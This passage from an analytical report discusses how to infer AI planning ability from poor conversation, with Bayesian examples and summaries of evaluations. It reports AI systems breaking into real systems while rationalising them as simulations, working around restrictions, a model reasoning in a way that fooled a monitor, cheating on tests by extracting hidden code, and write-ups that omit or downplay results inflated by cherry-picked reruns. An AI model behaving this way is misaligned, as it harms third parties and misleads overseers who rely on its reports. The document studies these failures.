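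Some of the gap may come from the scoring. If a model said it would encourage benevolence but didn't mention benevolence in its advice, that counted as a mismatch, even though a reply of ordinary length can't promote everything its writer approves of. The changes after reasoning are also small. Even so, a reader who took the reasoning text as a statement of what the model would do next would often have been wrong.

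A model's moral principles are no more stable when it explains them several times. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to reason as followers of a given ethical theory, such as one that forbids lying whatever the consequences. Each model answered three versions of a question about the same situation. With help from an AI system, the researchers translated the answers into a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the situation.

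Nokhiz and colleagues argue that developers can't align a system with human values if it doesn't keep to its own, which is a fair concern about a system that gives moral advice. But the researchers had assigned the models a theory to speak for, and nobody tested how the models would act. A model may contradict itself about the ethics of lying and still consistently tell customers what they want to hear.

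### How Anthropic judged its models' intentions

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge the intentions of several Claude models that had broken into real, unrelated computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to have believed the real systems were part of a simulation, because they had repeatedly written this in their reasoning text.

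In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then its researchers had done more than read the reasoning text. They stopped the record of an incident at various points and asked the model what was going on. They changed the evidence in the record and reran the model from there to see whether its actions changed. They also looked for signs of its beliefs in the network's internal activity.

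The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When separate copies of the model saw the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. So it was able to recognise evidence of real systems, but something about the situation made it interpret the evidence in a way that let it continue.

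The model's words also changed much more easily than its actions. Just before one harmful step, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the step stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned that route only when the record made it unmistakable that the system was real, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

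Its answers to questions were also inconsistent. When it admitted that it might be doing real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions 7% of the time. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when promised that the operators would not read the answer (27% versus 13%).

The model kept working towards the solution of the exercise through nearly 1,900 steps, which suggests that it had a settled purpose, though someone who read only its contradictory answers might have thought it had none. If anything, it pursued that purpose too persistently. A reminder to stay within the exercise made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

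The other models show why the same outcome can call for different judgments. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A research model that Anthropic had not released stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from similar points. Its stopping may therefore have been luck rather than a sign of good intentions.

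Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to escape oversight. If that is right, the models caused real harm with an aim no more sinister than that of the agent clearing disk space.

The conclusion deserves some caution, because Anthropic was judging its own product and its search may have missed a hidden goal. Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR. It calls its evidence from the network's internal activity weak, and it still trusts the reasoning text and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But an automated monitor that read the reasoning text would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's explanation that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too.

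Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), one of two more reports it published in October, describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged these much less severe than the break-ins and said they had little effect on anyone. But that describes only the outcome, and an agent that works around restrictions may have the same tendency to do so whether or not they protect anything valuable.

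Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If each run is scored simply as a failure or not, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or 0.79, which counts as mostly erratic by Hägele and colleagues' measure. The figure would be the same whether the nine runs were unrelated accidents or all resulted from one persistent tendency, and distinguishing between these required examining the records of what the model had done.

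## How to estimate planning ability when conversation is poor

A bad conversation should usually lower an observer's estimate of how well a system plans. The size of the drop should depend mainly on how often systems that plan well also converse badly.

### One bad conversation

Suppose the help-desk customer starts with no idea whether the model is a strong or a weak planner and gives each a 50% chance. Suppose also that strong planners become incoherent in 20% of their conversations and weak planners in 40%. These figures are only illustrative. Bayes' rule is simplest here in the form of odds:

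odds of a strong planner afterwards = odds before × (chance of incoherence if strong / chance of incoherence if weak)

The odds that the model is a strong planner start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 2, a chance of 1 in 3. She should lower her estimate of the model's planning ability, but it is still quite possible that the model plans well.

Now suppose she thinks strong planners are incoherent in only 2% of their conversations, and leaves the other figure at 40%. The odds fall to 1 to 20, a chance of about 5%, even though the conversation is the same. If she based her guess about strong planners on people she knows, the low estimate comes mostly from assuming that the AI is like them.

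For some kinds of conversation, 2% is far too low. Seven of the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested failed 57% to 64% of the database queries they received in pieces. If strong planners failed 57% of the time and weak ones 64%, one failure would lower the chance that a model is a strong planner only from 50% to 47%. This is a rough illustration of how little a failure can mean, because failing a query is not quite the same as talking incoherently and nobody had sorted these models by planning ability.

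Prior knowledge matters as well. The engineer has watched the model finish a long repair, so she might start at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. With the original 20% and 40%, the same bad chat lowers those odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. She and the customer can therefore disagree even if both reason correctly from the same transcript.

### Degrees of incoherence

Most systems are neither simply strong nor simply weak. If conversation and planning both follow a bell curve across a group of systems and have a correlation of r, then

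expected planning = r × z

chance of above-average planning = Φ(r·z / √(1 − r²))

Here z is how far a system's conversation is from the group's average, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The table gives the results for a system whose conversation is two standard deviations below average, worse than about 98% of the group.

| Correlation | Expected planning, in standard deviations | Chance of above-average planning |
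|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 below average | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 below average | 12% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 below average | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 below average | 0.002% |

If conversational ability and planning ability correlate at 0.3, dismissing the system as a below-average planner would be wrong about a quarter of the time, but at 0.9 it would almost never be wrong. A correlation near 0.9 is plausible only for groups that mix very old and very new models. Among current leading models, the correlation is probably much lower.

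What counts as "average" also depends on the group. A model that converses badly for a leading model of 2026 may still plan far better than anything from 2023, and a below-average planner in a strong group may be good enough to repair the program. The 0.002% figure is not very reliable in any case, because it assumes that the bell curve holds far out in the tail, where a single unusually built system like Cicero would break that assumption.

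A customer also sees only one conversation, which is a noisy measure of how a model usually talks. Noise weakens the correlation:

correlation with one conversation = correlation with usual conversation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation between single conversations that comes from lasting differences between models. If reliability is 0.25 and the underlying correlation between conversational and planning ability is 0.7, the correlation between a single conversation and planning ability is 0.35. After one very bad conversation, the chance that a model plans better than average is about 23%, compared with 2.5% if the correlation were 0.7.

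### Repeated failures with one cause

More conversations should help only if they can fail for different reasons. With the original figures, five independent bad conversations would halve the odds five times, to 1 to 32, or a 3% chance that the AI is a strong planner.

Suppose instead that one interface in ten has a fault that garbles every conversation, whoever is planning behind it. To keep the overall rates at 20% and 40%, strong planners must be incoherent in about 11% of conversations through a sound interface, and weak planners in 33%. The chances of five bad conversations in a row are then

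strong planner: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.100

weak planner: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.33⁵ ≈ 0.104

These are nearly equal, so the chance of a strong planner is back up to 49%. Five failures in a row are weaker evidence against a strong planner than one failure, because even a weak planner would probably have managed a good conversation by then if the interface worked. The failures are therefore mostly evidence that the interface is faulty.

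Faults of this kind can have large effects. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC, a test in which the model has to take a series of actions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from its context. A harness that kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of cutting it raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. Rerunning the test a hundred times through the official harness would have made the measurement more precise without correcting this fault. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that o1's scores on programming tests also varied widely with the framework used to run it.

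The customer would therefore learn more from one conversation with the same model in a different product than from a sixth conversation through the help desk.

### Widely shared failures

People often see a system's mistakes in a clip or screenshot that thousands of others have already shared. That conversation isn't a random sample, so any estimate of the system's planning ability has to account for how it was selected.

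Suppose a strong planner produces a spectacularly silly answer once in a million messages and a weak planner once in 10,000. If the customer got such an answer herself, it would be 100 times as likely to come from the weak planner. But the chance that somebody, somewhere, gets one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance per message and N is the number of messages. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions a collection of data on 8.3 million ChatGPT messages, a small sample of the product's traffic. Even with N at 8.3 million, the strong planner has a 99.98% chance of producing at least one silly answer, and the weak planner is practically certain to. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the existence of the clip shows almost nothing about which kind of planner made it.

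A clip of an AI talking nonsense shows that this failure can happen, which matters if one failure would be a disaster. Anyone with access to the AI can ask it the same question again. If it gives the same nonsense in 18 of 20 new attempts, the clip was typical, at least for that question.

Selective reporting can also make a system look better than it is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, whose study of AI research appears below, point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

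### Conversation as part of the job

In negotiation, a muddled conversation is direct evidence of poor planning, because losing track of the offers is itself bad strategy. Conversation is also part of the task when an agent has to coordinate a team or find out what an unsure client wants. For these tasks, an observer should use a likelihood ratio much further from 1, because the lapses that muddle the conversation also damage the plan.

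The best evidence of a model's planning ability in a negotiation is the deal it reaches. A negotiator can get a good or bad price regardless of how pleasant they are to talk to. A fair trial would give the model several negotiations with known limits on each side, and record the terms it reached and whether it could keep them.

### Trials that measure planning more directly

Direct evidence of planning ability soon outweighs a poor conversation. Suppose strong planners finish a certain long task 80% of the time and weak planners finish it 20% of the time. If the model that the customer gave a 1 in 3 chance of being a strong planner finishes the task, the odds that it is one rise from 1:2 to 2:1, a 67% chance. If it then finishes an unrelated task of the same difficulty, the chance rises to 89%.

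Such a trial should score the result and ignore the agent's commentary, but somebody has to check how the agent got it there. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete and found that the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that scoring must measure what the evaluator intended and be hard to game.

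An agent that cheats on a programming test by finding and exploiting a flaw in it has not shown that it can write the program, but it has shown some ability to find a way to reach a goal. Scoring the run as a failure may therefore understate the agent's strategic competence, even though scoring it as a success would overstate its programming ability.

Evaluators can also vary the communication while keeping the task the same, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did when they gave Cicero random messages. Suppose model A completes 90% of a set of repairs from a full brief and 60% when the details arrive over a conversation, while model B completes 40% and 35%. Model A has a conversational problem that hides good planning, and model B is poor at the repairs either way. The comparison needs a fair number of repairs. With 20 in each condition, the standard error of model A's 30-point gap is about 13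 points, so the gap is just large enough to distinguish from chance, but with five it would not be.

A full brief should contain the goal and the facts but not the plan. LogicStar's *CodeTaste* tests whether agents refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does) in the way human programmers chose to. Agents do well when the instructions specify the changes, but when given only a vague area to improve, the best agent matched the human choices 7.9% of the time. When GPT-5.2 proposed several plans before starting, and the testers picked the one closest to the human choice, the figure rose to 20.6%. Testing these agents only with detailed instructions would have measured how well they carry out somebody else's plan. But the humans' choice isn't the only good one, so a low match rate doesn't prove bad planning.

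When a model still fails, METR (2024) recommends making some basic improvements to its set-up and then sorting the remaining failures by how easily more work would fix them. METR adds that this makes it harder for a developer to make a capable model look weak by adjusting it to fail the test's particular tasks.

### TasteVal and the fixed helper

An agent's result normally depends on both its choices and how well it carries them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by dividing AI research tasks between two models. The model being tested, called the Researcher, decides which experiment to run and describes it in words. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher uses them to choose the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on one powerful chip or 120 hours have passed.

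Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published a similar one. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts text well in all nine. It might begin by giving every language an equal share. But there are only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would read each Zulu page more than four times, and the Researcher has to decide whether the repetition is worth the space in the selection. Each trial uses some of the 40 hours.

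A clever helper could make a weak planner look better by quietly improving its ideas. To prevent this, the Coder was told not to fill important gaps. One monitoring model rejected any description so vague that the Coder would have had to make research decisions, and another checked that the Coder's reports contained no advice.

The score compares each model with human experts who worked through the same Coder:

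compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

Both figures are the hours needed to reach the final result of whichever did worse, the expert or the model. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt at each task.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its final results improved on a deliberately naive solution by only about 14% more than the experts' did, so its main advantage was speed. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

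The monitor's rejections also make it possible to compare how well each Researcher explained its experiments with how well it chose them. The percentages below are the share of descriptions that the monitor rejected.

| Researcher | Descriptions rejected | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2% | 2.30 |
| Best human experts | 12% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 0.21 |
| o1 | 11% | 0.07 |
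| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 0.01 |

The experts and o1 had about the same share of descriptions rejected, but the experts matched o1's final results with only about 7% of its computing time. GPT-5.4 nearly always described its experiments acceptably but chose them much less well than the experts did. Only GPT-3.5, with more than half its descriptions rejected, was so unclear that an observer could safely have dismissed its planning ability.

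Three-quarters of the human rejections were for missing details, which is a milder fault than self-contradiction. The experts also improved, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten chip hours than in the first ten. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, but the same omissions would have hurt the experts' results in a job where every misunderstanding wastes a day.

So TasteVal separates planning from coding, but not from language. A Researcher that planned well but couldn't explain itself at all would score nothing. Separating out the coding also made little difference to Opus 4.8, the only model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested both ways. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, which is unsurprising because the Coder was also Opus 4.8. The split should matter more for a model that plans well but codes badly.

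The tasks also come with a quick, reliable score, which real plans often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in versions of four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never had to work without the score. The tasks didn't involve choosing a problem or facing an opponent, either. Models were worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Early on, those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

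Another way to isolate judgement is to ask models which of two plans is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. This method needs no experiments and hardly any conversation. But it treats expert opinion as the correct answer, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points when it rightly disagreed with them.

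### Confident reports of weak results

A good account of a plan can mislead as much as a bad one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip hours to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

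Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and excluding the part of the gain that broke the spirit of the task, it achieved 15%.

The models' write-ups gave a very different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results, and their reasoning text showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described the models' methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

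A confident report is good evidence of success only if failures seldom produce one, and both failures here did. Other agents have the same problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier study that found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of its coding agents' research tasks, and notes that a paper can read as sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. *rTaste* (2026) adds that agents are overconfident about their own success even on coding tasks where success is clearly defined. An observer who relied on the reports would make the opposite mistake to the customer's and overestimate the agent's competence.

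Epoch's test can't show which ability was missing. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out remain bottlenecks. A fixed helper like TasteVal's would have separated the two abilities. The test also covers only one invention and compares the models with a published success, a standard many human research projects never reach.

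### Good engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a more open task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling a language model's personality and one about detecting when a model for tables of data has become unreliable. For each question, it had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results.

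The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clearly rejected. Quality and clarity were scored separately, which is rare and useful here.

| Paper | Quality (out of 4) | Clarity (out of 4) | Overall (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tables of data | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The harder-to-read paper was the better of the two, though two papers are too few to establish a pattern. The first drafts were so obscure that Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to make them more accessible before the review. Bad writing therefore can't fully explain the rejections, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments.

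The run records show poor planning more directly than the papers do. The agent working on personality set aside 42 hours to explore approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and spent the rest of its time defending the claim that nothing would work. Both finished with more than half their model budget unused.

Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, such as that the personality traits were hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Someone who read only the reviews might have thought the system understood its situation very well. In a sense it did, but that understanding had little effect on what it did next.

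These runs partly support the customer's judgment. The agents gradually lost track of their instructions, including the limits on length and the rules about exploration, partly because they had to condense their earlier text. This is plausibly related to a model forgetting what it told a customer two replies ago. If so, a help-desk model's contradicting itself within a few minutes is some evidence that it would struggle with projects that last for days. It is much weaker evidence about a repair in which the model sees the goal again each time a test fails.

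Unlike Epoch's researchers, Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. One reviewer complained that the writing was "dense and heavily hedged". The agents in Epoch's study oversold weak work, while those in the Kirgis study hedged it heavily, and readers couldn't judge the quality of the research from the writing style in either study.

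The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures, so the original harness probably didn't cause them. But the human authors had spent months on their papers, and the models are no longer the newest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capability index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
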